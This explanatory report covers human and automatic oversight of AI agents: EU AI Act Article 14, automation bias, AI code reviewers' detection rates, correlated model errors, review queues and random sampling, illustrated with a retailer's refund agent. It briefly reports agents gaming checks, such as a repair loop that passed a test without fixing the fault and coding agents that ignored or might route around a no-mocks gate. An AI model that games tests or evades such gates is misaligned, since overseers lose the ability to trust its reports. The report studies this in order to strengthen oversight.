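The European Union has written automation bias into law. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias
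- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

The measures must be proportionate to the risk and to how independently the system acts. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses. Separate confirmation matters because sharing a screen did little to help Skitka's pairs.

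The rules apply only to high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the areas covered by Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education and law enforcement. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms both dates, which an amendment in July 2026 moved back. A system in use before its start date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so an organisation whose pipeline keeps regenerating an agent should ask a lawyer what counts as a significant change.

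An agent that handles ordinary refunds is unlikely to be high-risk. If the retailer used the same pipeline to build an agent that screens job applicants, Article 14 would probably apply. The retailer might then count as both the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that deployers of high-risk systems must make sure the people overseeing those systems are competent. Article 14 concerns oversight during use, so reviewing the mapping before release would not be enough.

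The experiments give only weak support for the duty to keep people aware of automation bias, because explaining the bias reduced one kind of error and left the other unchanged. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and gives too little weight to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A provider can print a warning, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer handles in an hour. The paper also finds the duty hard to enforce, and the Act's article sets no detection rate that an overseer must reach.

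### Can an oversight rule make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. The rules may do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of whoever chose the system. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to review both before the algorithm is adopted.

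People do add value in some settings, and the meta-analysis found a clear gain where they were better than the AI. This doesn't contradict Green, who objects that policies assume oversight works without checking that it does. Article 14 requires more than a signature, since the overseer must be able to understand, override and stop the system. Those powers are necessary, but an overseer who doesn't notice an error will not use them.

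Removing the reviewer would leave the flawed system in place with one fewer check. Green instead proposes shifting the burden of proof to the organisation that wants to use the system. A company can adopt this idea without waiting for a law.

Before release, the retailer could decide to let the agent pay refunds by itself only if the 95% interval for the share of planted errors found in review is entirely above 50%. The head of refunds found 12 of 20, or 60%, but the interval extends down to 39%, so the review has not yet met that standard. Until further tests show that it does, the agent would draft refunds for staff to send, even if she has signed the mapping.

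## Running automatic checks before the expert looks

Several kinds of automatic check, including the structural checks on the mapping, can run before the head of refunds looks. The cheapest should run first, so that the retailer doesn't pay for a model to read a row that refers to a nonexistent field.

| Order | Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Format and types | The file is readable and the refund limit is a number | Whether it is the right number |
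| 2 | Structure | Each row names a tool and an argument that exist, and each rule has a row | Whether the condition matches the meaning of the clause |
| 3 | Tests | The code gives the expected results on the cases tried | Other cases, and expected results that are themselves wrong |
| 4 | AI reviewer | A model has found possible defects, or has found none | Defects the model missed, and whether its findings are real |
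| 5 | Expert | The agent follows the policy as the refunds desk understands it | Errors the expert overlooks |

Work that fails any of the first three checks can go back to the pipeline without involving the expert. An AI reviewer, a model that checks the work of another model or of another run of the same model, makes more mistakes than those checks, so a person should judge its findings before anyone changes a payment rule.

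*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar order of checks, which Meta uses for many of its code changes. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code. A statistical model then scores the risk that a change will cause an incident, and a language model reads the changes that score low enough. A change that fails any check goes to a person. The system has reviewed about 535,000 changes and released about 332,000. The changes it released caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, but the system selects low-risk changes, so the comparison does not show that it reviews better than people do.

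### Format, structure and tests

A format check rejects a refund limit entered as "five hundred" but accepts 5,000 in place of 500. Structural checks like those in NOMOS also catch rules that could never work. Neither kind of check can detect a valid rule that differs from the stated policy.

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026), agents translated a textbook into the proof-checking language Lean. A language model compared the translated statements with the book and judged that 42% of them differed in meaning, although Lean had accepted them. In another team's translation of a different book, the share was 18%. Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 18. In the other two, the model had been too strict.

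Some translations covered only part of a statement, and others added a condition that was not in the book. One translation replaced a result for matrices of any size with separate results for sizes one to seven. A refund mapping could go wrong in the same way if the policy covers all faulty goods and the row covers only those sold at full price.

Tests can expose such a row, but only if their expected results come from somewhere other than the row itself. A pipeline may also satisfy a test without fixing the fault, as Amazon's repair loop did when it changed the averaging window. Sharma and Garrote, in *Maintaining Code Quality at Agent Speed*, describe a similar problem at Salesforce. Their team asked coding agents not to use mocks, which are stand-ins for real parts of a system, but the agents complied only some of the time. The team then added an automatic gate that rejected any change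 containing a mock. The gate worked more reliably, but they warn that an agent may get around it by writing a mock under another name. In the refund case, a mock order system that always returns a delivery date would hide the fault that appears when the date is blank.

### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer receives the artefact, the requirement it should meet and instructions on what counts as a defect. It may also be able to search the rest of the code and run its own tests. It returns a list of findings, a verdict, or both.

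OpenAI developed an early automatic check called CriticGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. Contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly. Because the researchers knew where the inserted bugs were, they could count how many each critic found.

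CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. Those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. But the model also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. The experiments used mostly short pieces of code, so they did not show whether a critic could find a fault spread across several files.

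OpenAI's later reviewer can read the whole codebase and run it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these abilities helped a model find more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. OpenAI now runs the reviewer on every internal pull request.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

The most useful measures are the share of real defects a reviewer finds and the share of sound items it wrongly flags. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* measured both on 90 patches that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Stricter tests and a later recheck classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Claude models reviewed each patch at several effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

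| Model and effort setting | Wrong patches stopped, out of 55 | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 | Average cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 18 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 29 | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 30 | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 28 | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 27 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

At its best setting, the AI reviewer stopped 55% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% of the correct ones. These figures suit the retailer's question well because they measure what an AI reviewer adds after the tests have run. If one patch in six were wrong, about 9% of the accepted patches would still be wrong. The true rate may be lower, since a later analysis judged that 32 of the 55 wrong patches failed tests for behaviour that nobody had clearly requested. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses this kind of review.

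*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found lower detection rates. It tested AI reviewers on 174 past changes to public software that had each introduced a defect developers later fixed. The best systems found about a third of these defects. They used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since overtaken.

Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, although AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. A comment can be useful without identifying the most important defect, so a buyer who judged this tool only by the quality of its comments would probably overrate it.

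AI reviewers may do much worse on plain-language rules than on code. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three of them on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. They raised only 1.3%, 3.2% and 3.9% of the valid concerns that human reviewers had raised. Their best results, 6% to 7%, were on outdated instructions, which they could check against explicit evidence. Not every human concern is a defect, but AI reviewers may also miss problems in the refund mapping, where the head of refunds relies on knowledge that nobody has written down.

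Developers report a similar cause for wrong comments on code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% blamed the reviewer's missing knowledge of the project, and 28% blamed its lack of access to code or documents outside the change. Nearly half gave the reviewer more of this material. The retailer could do the same by supplying the approved policy and a description of each field.

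Companies often report the share of a reviewer's comments that lead to a change, because they can measure it without knowing which defects actually exist. At OpenAI, the share is 52.7%. This measure leaves out defects the reviewer missed, and a developer may change a line without fixing the problem.

Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, simulated 441 review comments on small programs that changed over time. A rule that treated a comment as resolved once the line it referred to had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the checks where the problem was still present. Another method stopped checking after the first successful repair and missed every problem that came back. Because Alenezi constructed the revision histories, these results do not describe real projects. The retailer can avoid both mistakes by keeping a test for each confirmed defect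 and running it on every new version.

Monperrus would let agents decide on most changes, but Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people rather than decide alone whether to accept a change. People also miss many defects, so AI reviewers' low detection rates do not settle whether they should decide alone on routine code.

### What false alarms cost the expert

Even a fairly accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when defects are rare. Suppose the retailer has used the pipeline for many policies and now has 1,000 mapping rows, of which 20 are wrong. If the AI reviewer flags 80% of the wrong rows and 10% of the sound ones, it flags 16 wrong rows and 98 sound ones.

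| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rows | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound rows | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The expert receives 114 rows, and only 16 of them, or one in seven, are wrong. The other four wrong rows pass unseen.

At two minutes a row, she needs 3 hours and 48 minutes for the flagged rows, compared with more than 33 hours for all 1,000. If she recognises 70% of the wrong rows she reads, she finds about 11 with the filter and 14 without it. The filter therefore saves $2,953 of her time, but she misses 2.8 more defects. It is worth using unless an escaped defect costs at least about $1,055 more than fixing it at this stage. This estimate leaves out the cost of running the model and assumes she stays equally alert when six in seven flags are false.

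A better pipeline would reduce her work only slightly. If it produced only 2 wrong rows, the reviewer would still flag about 101 rows, and fewer than two of those would be real defects. Halving the reviewer's false-alarm rate would help far more, cutting the original 114 flagged rows to 65.

Trębacz and colleagues use a formula to decide which findings to show:

> Value of a finding = chance it is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × harm from a false alarm

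Checking all 114 rows costs $380, so catching the 16 real defects must save an average of at least $24 each to break even. If the expert sometimes "corrected" sound rows, causing an average of $5 of harm per false alarm, the break-even figure would rise to $54.

OpenAI accepts that its reviewer will miss some defects in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The retailer might choose the opposite for payment limits, where a missed defect is expensive. It should also have someone read some of the unflagged rows, chosen by how much harm an error could do. A random sample of 100 of the 886 would have only about a 38% chance of including any of the four wrong ones.

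### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistake

An AI reviewer adds less when it tends to make the same errors as the model that built the mapping. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second comparison of 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

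Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Buying the two best models from two suppliers may therefore give the retailer less protection than it expects.

Suppose, for example, that the builder misreads 100 of 1,000 policy clauses. The reviewer, working alone, also gets 90% of them right. It interprets each clause for itself and flags any row that disagrees with its reading. In the first column below, the two models' errors are unrelated. In the second, the reviewer misreads half of the clauses the builder misread, and when both misread a clause, they give the same wrong reading as often as in the first comparison by Kim and colleagues.

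| | Unrelated errors | Related errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses the builder misreads | 100 | 100 |
| Of those, clauses the reviewer also misreads | 10 | 50 |
| Of those, clauses where both choose the same wrong reading | 3 | 30 |
| Builder's errors that the reviewer flags | 97 | 70 |

The reviewer is 90% accurate in both columns but misses ten times as many errors in the second. The retailer should therefore test a reviewer on errors from its own pipeline, since a general accuracy score would be the same in both cases.

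Adding more models helps less than it could because they tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* cites a test in which single AI reviewers found 20% to 32% of the problems in code and four together found 41.5%. If their misses were unrelated, four reviewers that each found 20% would together find 59%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

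OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Authors revised their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by the company's Codex agent, compared with 53% for changes written by people. Shared blind spots could explain part of the gap, but the two groups of changes may also differ in other ways. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the model avoids its own checks.

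A reviewer from another model family is still a sensible choice, and Meek and colleagues used one for their second check for this reason. Giving the reviewer different evidence may help more. For example, a reviewer that can see a real order record might notice that the "delivery date" field holds the date a parcel left the warehouse.

### The healthcare platform whose checks failed

In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) studied what happens when someone who cannot read code depends on automatic checks. Coding agents built a platform for a healthcare practice to handle scheduling and payroll and help with notes. The woman in charge had no formal training in software engineering. The researchers interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

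She approved the approach for each feature before an agent wrote the code. The change then went through tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the earlier conversation. She tried the change in a private copy of the system before deciding whether to release it. Agents had no access to live data. For difficult decisions, she could also ask models from several companies the same question.

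This worked well for pages and workflows that she could try herself. The clearest failures concerned things she could not see:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running and reported no failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so missing checks disappeared from the total.
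- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

Ferris and Bonilla compared the checks the project had accumulated with three public lists of common security weaknesses and the US rules on protecting health data. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%, even though the project had not consulted any of these sources when building them. However, the agents' models may have learned these public standards in training, and having a check for a weakness does not mean that the check works.

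The study covers one project and relies on the account of the operator, who also designed the process. It has no comparison project, so it can't show whether the checks reduced defects. It also doesn't establish that the platform was secure or met the health-data rules. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the builder, so they may have missed the same kinds of problems. The failures are still useful evidence, because one documented case is enough to show that a reassuring report can be wrong.

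### What a check has to prove

Each failure suggests a requirement that the retailer can apply to its own checks.

| Requirement | Weak refund check | Better refund check |
|---|---|---|
| It observes the outcome | The refund tool returned "success" | The payment record shows the approved amount, paid once to the right customer |
| It proves that it ran | No alarm arrived overnight | A dated record lists how many refunds the check examined, and its absence raises an alarm |
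| It reports gaps | All 30 checks that returned a result passed | Of 40 planned checks, 30 passed and 10 returned nothing |
| It has limited power to act | The monitor reverses any payment that looks wrong | The monitor holds that payment and alerts a person |

Limiting what an automatic check can do matters because even a good check will sometimes be wrong. A monitor that wrongly holds one refund for an hour does little damage, but one that can shut down the whole refund service might cause more harm than the fault it was looking for. Meta also limits automatic approval. When its system approves a change written by software, the change waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it.

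A check can appear to meet all four requirements and still miss the fault it was written to find. The healthcare operator dealt with this by recreating known failures and confirming that the tests detected them. Sharma and Garrote's team does something similar with mutation testing, in which software makes small changes to the code, such as reversing a comparison, and reruns the tests. If every test still passes, the tests were not properly checking that part of the code.

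The retailer can test any of its checks in this way:

1. An engineer copies the tools and data to a place where they cannot pay anyone.
2. She confirms that the check passes on the sound version.
3. She plants one fault that the check should catch. For the refund limit, she could change "over $500" to "$500 or over". A test with a refund of exactly $500 should then fail.
4. She runs the check as the pipeline would and confirms that it reports this fault and that the alert reaches the right person.
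5. She removes the fault, then switches the check off or gives it an empty file. The report should show a gap instead of a pass.

The equivalent test for a backup is to restore it to an empty system and compare the records. An AI reviewer needs many planted faults and several runs, because it may catch a fault once and miss it the next time. The retailer should also include real errors from earlier mappings, as it should when measuring people. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted differed from natural ones and were harder for people to catch. The retailer should repeat the test whenever it changes the AI reviewer's model or instructions, since either can affect what the reviewer finds.

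## Staffing review and choosing what people read in a large organisation

Automatic checks reduce the number of items that reach an expert. But a large retailer may run dozens of agent-building pipelines, and the same few people may have to review the output of all of them. If work arrives faster than they can read it, either the work waits or they read it less carefully.

### How a review queue behaves

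Suppose one reviewer can finish an average of 10 items a day. Items arrive at random, some take her much longer than others, and she handles them in order of arrival. The standard model of such a queue gives a simple result:

> Average days from submission to completion = 1 ÷ (items she can finish in a day − items that arrive in a day)

| Items arriving each day | Share of her time in use | Average time from submission to completion | Average number of unfinished items |
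|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | Half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 12 | 100% | Keeps rising | Grows by 2 a day |

Delays appear well before a reviewer is overloaded, because she can't use the free time from a quiet morning on a busy afternoon. Increasing her work from 8 items a day to 9.5 adds only 19%, but the average item takes four times as long. Small reductions also have a large effect. If an automatic check removes one item in 19, arrivals fall from 9.5 to 9 a day and the delay halves.

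At 12 items a day, 40 items are waiting after 20 working days, and a new one takes about four days to get through.

The delays depend on how much the work varies. If every review took the same time, the average delay would be 0.3 days at 8 arrivals a day and just over one day at 9.5. Rejected work also adds to the queue. Suppose 8 new items arrive each day and the reviewer sends back a fifth of what she reads. If corrected items return to her with the same chance of rejection, she has 10 reviews to do each day, which is all she can manage, so the queue never settles at a stable length.

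A second reviewer makes a large difference. If 12 items arrive a day and two such reviewers share one queue, they finish each item about 0.16 days after it arrives, on average. If each has a separate queue of 6 items a day, the average is 0.25 days. Two reviewers can share a queue only if both can judge any item in it, so a recruiter could not help with the refunds queue.

The reviewer can also shorten the queue by reading faster. If 12 items arrive each day and she goes from reading 10 a day to 13, the average delay settles at one day. A manager who watches only the delay would see an improvement, even if the reviewer now misses more defects.

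### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company through this kind of overload. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set several hundred engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured progress by pull requests merged per engineer each month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and the main comparisons use the 564 developers active in at least three months.

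| Measure | Before | By April 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened each month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) | Average for each active developer among the 564 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% | All pull requests except those opened by bots |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% | The same |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% | The same |
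| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% | The same |

The fall from 89% to 68% covers all of these pull requests, whether or not they were written with AI. By the end, about 90% carried the company's AI label. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the label were about as likely as the others to get a human review. Human review had therefore fallen for both groups. The shares reviewed by people and by AI add up to 152%, so at least 52% of pull requests had both kinds of review.

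Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. In the queue model, a reviewer who used to receive 5 items a day would now receive 10, and her queue would keep growing. The company avoided this mostly by letting more work go ahead without human review. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records can't show which.

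Work that got a thorough review still had to wait. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall merge times recovered because fewer pull requests went through this review queue.

The usual signs of poor quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and the share merged drifted from 91% to 85%. After merging AI-labelled work, authors opened more bug fixes, but new features increased by nearly the same amount. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, the measures miss defects that nobody has found yet, and the merge rate is a weaker indicator of quality when software does much of the approving.

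AI may not have caused the whole doubling either, because developers chose when to start using the tools and output was rising across the company at the same time. The researchers' preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times within each developer's own work. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so review queues elsewhere may grow more slowly.

A wider comparison suggests that human review depends heavily on who submits the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was lower for those that did, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The review rate for contributors the paper calls fleet operators fell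 below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agent tools were in use, so AI cannot fully explain why their rate is low.

### Does review limit what firms deliver?

If people are the bottleneck, faster coding should lead to a much smaller increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Coding activity rose by 40%, 140% and 180% with successive generations of AI tools. But the 180% increase in coding activity came with increases of only 50% in projects and 30% in releases. App marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps, but total use did not increase.

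The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that if AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, firms increase their use of AI relative to people by only about 2.5%. AI and people therefore mostly do different parts of the job, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other. The estimate covers all human work between code and release, so it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from review. Demirer and Musolff are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which sells coding tools.

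MIT Sloan reports that Demirer advises finding where people spend too much time and seeing whether AI can take over. That works for steps such as filling in a release form. Before handing a review to AI, the retailer also has to ask what problems the reviewer was catching.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, found a similar gap in data from 500 companies and 100,000 engineers. Their preliminary paper found faster coding but no significant increase in features shipped, according to Jellyfish, which supplied the data. Jellyfish lists code review as one possible reason, along with requirements, testing and coordination between teams. It also suggests engineers may have spent the time they saved on more thorough reviews, which would be a benefit. The finding does not show which explanation is right.

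Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, also examined whether AI frees engineers for other work. They classified about 17 million tasks. Before AI, 54% of an engineer's monthly tasks were coding jobs that needed little knowledge of the company. Adopting AI raised that share by one percentage point, so a retailer shouldn't assume that engineers will use the time they save to review more. The analysis covers interactive tools such as GitHub Copilot, and autonomous agents may have a different effect.

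Engineers disagree about whether AI speeds up code review. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 400 engineers for its *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* report. In its 2026 results, 28% used AI tools for code review, up from 17% in a 2025 survey, though the two surveys may have reached different people. LeadDev also found that 29% thought reviews took longer with AI, while 24% reported saving time. These are impressions rather than measured times. The report also covers feature flags, which several vendors sell, so buyers may want to check who sponsored it.

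### What oversight costs

There appears to be no public, audited figure for the hours or pay that firms spend on reviewing AI-written work. The closest data come from the company that He and colleagues studied, whose records include tool spending and delay. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The researchers note that this excludes engineering and review time.

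A rough calculation suggests that this omission could matter. Each developer opened about 44 pull requests a month by the end, and people reviewed 68% of them, or about 30. Assuming each review takes 15 minutes and an hour of a reviewer's time costs $100, the reviews would cost about $750 per developer per month, nearly as much as the tool. However, a silent approval may take only seconds.

At the same company, AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable ones without the label. The number of review rounds was the same, so the delay does not appear to come from extra corrections. The AI-labelled work may have been harder in ways the researchers could not measure.

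Reviewer fatigue may be an even bigger problem, but the evidence is anecdotal. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes engineers who are burning out from too much thorough code review and reviewing less well as a result.

The retailer can get better numbers for its own staff by logging, for a month, how many minutes each review takes, how long each item waits, and how much time people spend correcting the problems reviewers find. It should also budget for unassigned time. A reviewer who is busy for 80% of an eight-hour day has 1.6 hours left, which costs $160 a day. That time keeps the queue short, and she can use some of it to read samples of completed work, because nobody is waiting for those.

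### How many random items to read

When people cannot read everything, a random sample can put a limit on how many defects remain. The calculation starts from the chance that a sample contains no defects:

> Chance that all the items in a random sample are sound = (1 − defect rate) ^ number of items

If 5% of items are defective, a random sample of 60 has a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of containing no defective items. So a reviewer who finds no defects in 60 random items can conclude with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below about 5%. To lower that limit to 1%, she needs to check 300 items and find no defects, since 0.99^300 is 4.9%. When she finds no defects, she can estimate the limit by dividing 3 by the number of items checked.

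| Random items read, with no defects | Defect rate is probably below | Time at 3 minutes an item | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 3 hours | $300 |
| 300 | 1% | 15 hours | $1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 hours | $15,000 |

The sample size needed barely depends on how many items the agent handles, so a sample of 60 refunds is as informative about 200,000 refunds as about 2,000. But a defect rate below 5% could still mean nearly 10,000 wrong refunds out of 200,000. Finding one defect among the 60 raises the upper limit on the defect rate from about 5% to 7.7%.

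The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every defect she reads. In the planted-error test described earlier, the head of refunds found 60%. If that is her true detection rate, finding no defects in a sample of 60 shows only that the defect rate is below about 8%. She would need to read about 100 items without finding a defect to show that the rate is below 5%, and about 500 to show that it is below 1%.

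The retailer should not combine many agents in one small sample. Suppose it has 20 agents that each handle the same amount of work, and one is wrong 40% of the time while the others make no errors. The overall defect rate is 2%, and a combined sample of 60 items has about a 30% chance of containing no defects. Sampling 60 items from each agent would almost certainly expose the bad one, but would take 60 hours instead of three. A faster option is to take larger samples from new or recently changed agents.

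### Why the doubtful cases are not enough

Reviewers often read only the cases where the agent reports low confidence, as in the second phase of Salesforce's schedule. Suppose the refund agent makes 10,000 decisions a month.

| Agent's confidence | Decisions | Share wrong | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| High | 9,000 | 2% | 180 |

A reviewer who reads every low-confidence decision and judges each one correctly finds 100 errors. She never sees the other 180, which are 64% of the total. If an engineer then improves how the agent handles low-confidence cases, the reviewer's monthly count might fall from 100 to 20 while the other 180 remain. The retailer would report an 80% improvement, although total errors had fallen by only 29%.

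Errors in the mapping are especially likely to stay hidden because an agent's confidence reflects how clearly the rule applies to the case, not whether the rule is correct. An agent that counts 30 days from the wrong date can still be highly confident, because the subtraction is easy and the field is never blank.

Reading the doubtful cases is still a good use of the reviewer's time. At 20 decisions an hour, she finds two errors an hour among them, compared with 0.4 among the high-confidence decisions. But she should also read a random sample of the high-confidence ones. In a sample of 300, she can expect to see about six errors, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.2%. A sample of 60 would contain no errors about 30% of the time.

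### Allocating the experts' time

He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as they plan output. They advise setting targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which work can go ahead without human review. The retailer's plan could work as follows.

1. The retailer lists the kinds of decision its agents make. One agent may need several entries, since a refund agent also prints return labels.
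2. A person reviews every item that is irreversible or regulated before it takes effect. Nearly every payment is hard to recover, so the retailer also sets an amount below which it will accept the loss.
3. For everything else, the retailer chooses the highest defect rate it will tolerate and works out the sample size.
4. Software picks the sample at random after the agent has acted, so that neither the agent nor the team that built it can tell which items a person will read. The sample includes refusals.
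5. The retailer increases the review wherever the sample reveals too many defects, and reduces it only after several clean samples.
6. Managers add up the hours. If the experts don't have enough time, the retailer delays new agents or restricts their permissions.

The table shows one such plan, with invented numbers.

| Decision | Number a month | What people read | Minutes for each | Hours a month |
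|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $500 | 120 | All | 5 | 10 |
| Rejections of job applicants | 80 | All | 15 | 20 |
| Refunds up to $500, and refusals | 4,000 | 300 at random | 3 | 15 |
| Store credit up to $50 | 2,000 | 60 at random | 3 | 3 |
| Return labels | 3,000 | 60 at random | 3 | 3 |

The total is 51 hours, or $5,100 a month. Reading everything would take 480 hours and cost $48,000. Only the decisions in the first two rows can delay anyone, because the samples come from finished work, so reviewers should handle those decisions first. But a busy department will be tempted to skip the samples every month, so someone needs to report how many it has read.

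Suppose the sample of 300 smaller refunds and refusals contains 6 errors. The measured error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the 4,000 decisions probably include between 30 and 170 errors. Reading all 4,000 would take 200 hours and cost $20,000. If an average error costs $60, the expected loss is $4,800, so reading them all would cost far more than it saved.

The errors may point to a cheaper response. If five of the six involve opened goods, and the agent handles 400 such returns a month, a person can review all 400 before the agent acts. This costs $2,000 a month and could prevent about $4,000 in losses. The review is also temporary, because the head of refunds can find the faulty row in the mapping and have the pipeline correct it. She would then check a new random sample of these returns before letting the agent handle them alone again.

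A measure of risk should include the size of the loss as well as the number of errors. Finding no errors in sixty return labels is reassuring because a bad label does little harm. The same result would not be enough for a tool that can delete customer records, because it doesn't rule out an error rate of one in 20, which could be disastrous.

### Who owns the decision

O'Brien (2025), in *Engineers buck against 'vibe-coding' label*, reports the view that responsibility still lies with the humans behind the code. In a large organisation, the people behind an agent may include the policy's author, the engineer who ran the pipeline, the reviewer and the manager who set the deadline, so responsibility is even easier to divide than in a mapping review.

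A contributor's ownership of the code can affect how closely others review their changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source pull requests that people had written with AI. Of the merged pull requests, 79.0% had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. This might be because projects give newcomers simpler tasks, but a company would normally want more review of work by people who don't know its systems.

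The retailer should name one person to be responsible for the results of each kind of decision. For refunds, this is the head of refunds, who decides what defect rate is acceptable and can stop the agent without asking the team that built it. An engineer is responsible for the code and permissions. Monperrus would leave routine code to AI reviewers, but someone still has to decide what counts as routine.

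The team that built the pipeline should not be able to reduce the sample, because a smaller sample makes its agents look better and speeds up its releases. At the company He and colleagues studied, the official measure showed that output had doubled but didn't show that people were reviewing a smaller share of the work.

The owner also needs enough hours to do the job. If the plan requires 31 hours of refunds review a month and the head of refunds has 15, her manager should move work to another expert or agree in writing to accept a higher defect rate.

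### Losing the ability to review

The head of refunds can spot a wrong date field because she has spent years deciding returns. Once an agent decides them, she gets less practice. New staff may never gain the same experience, because the agent now handles the routine cases that staff used to learn on.

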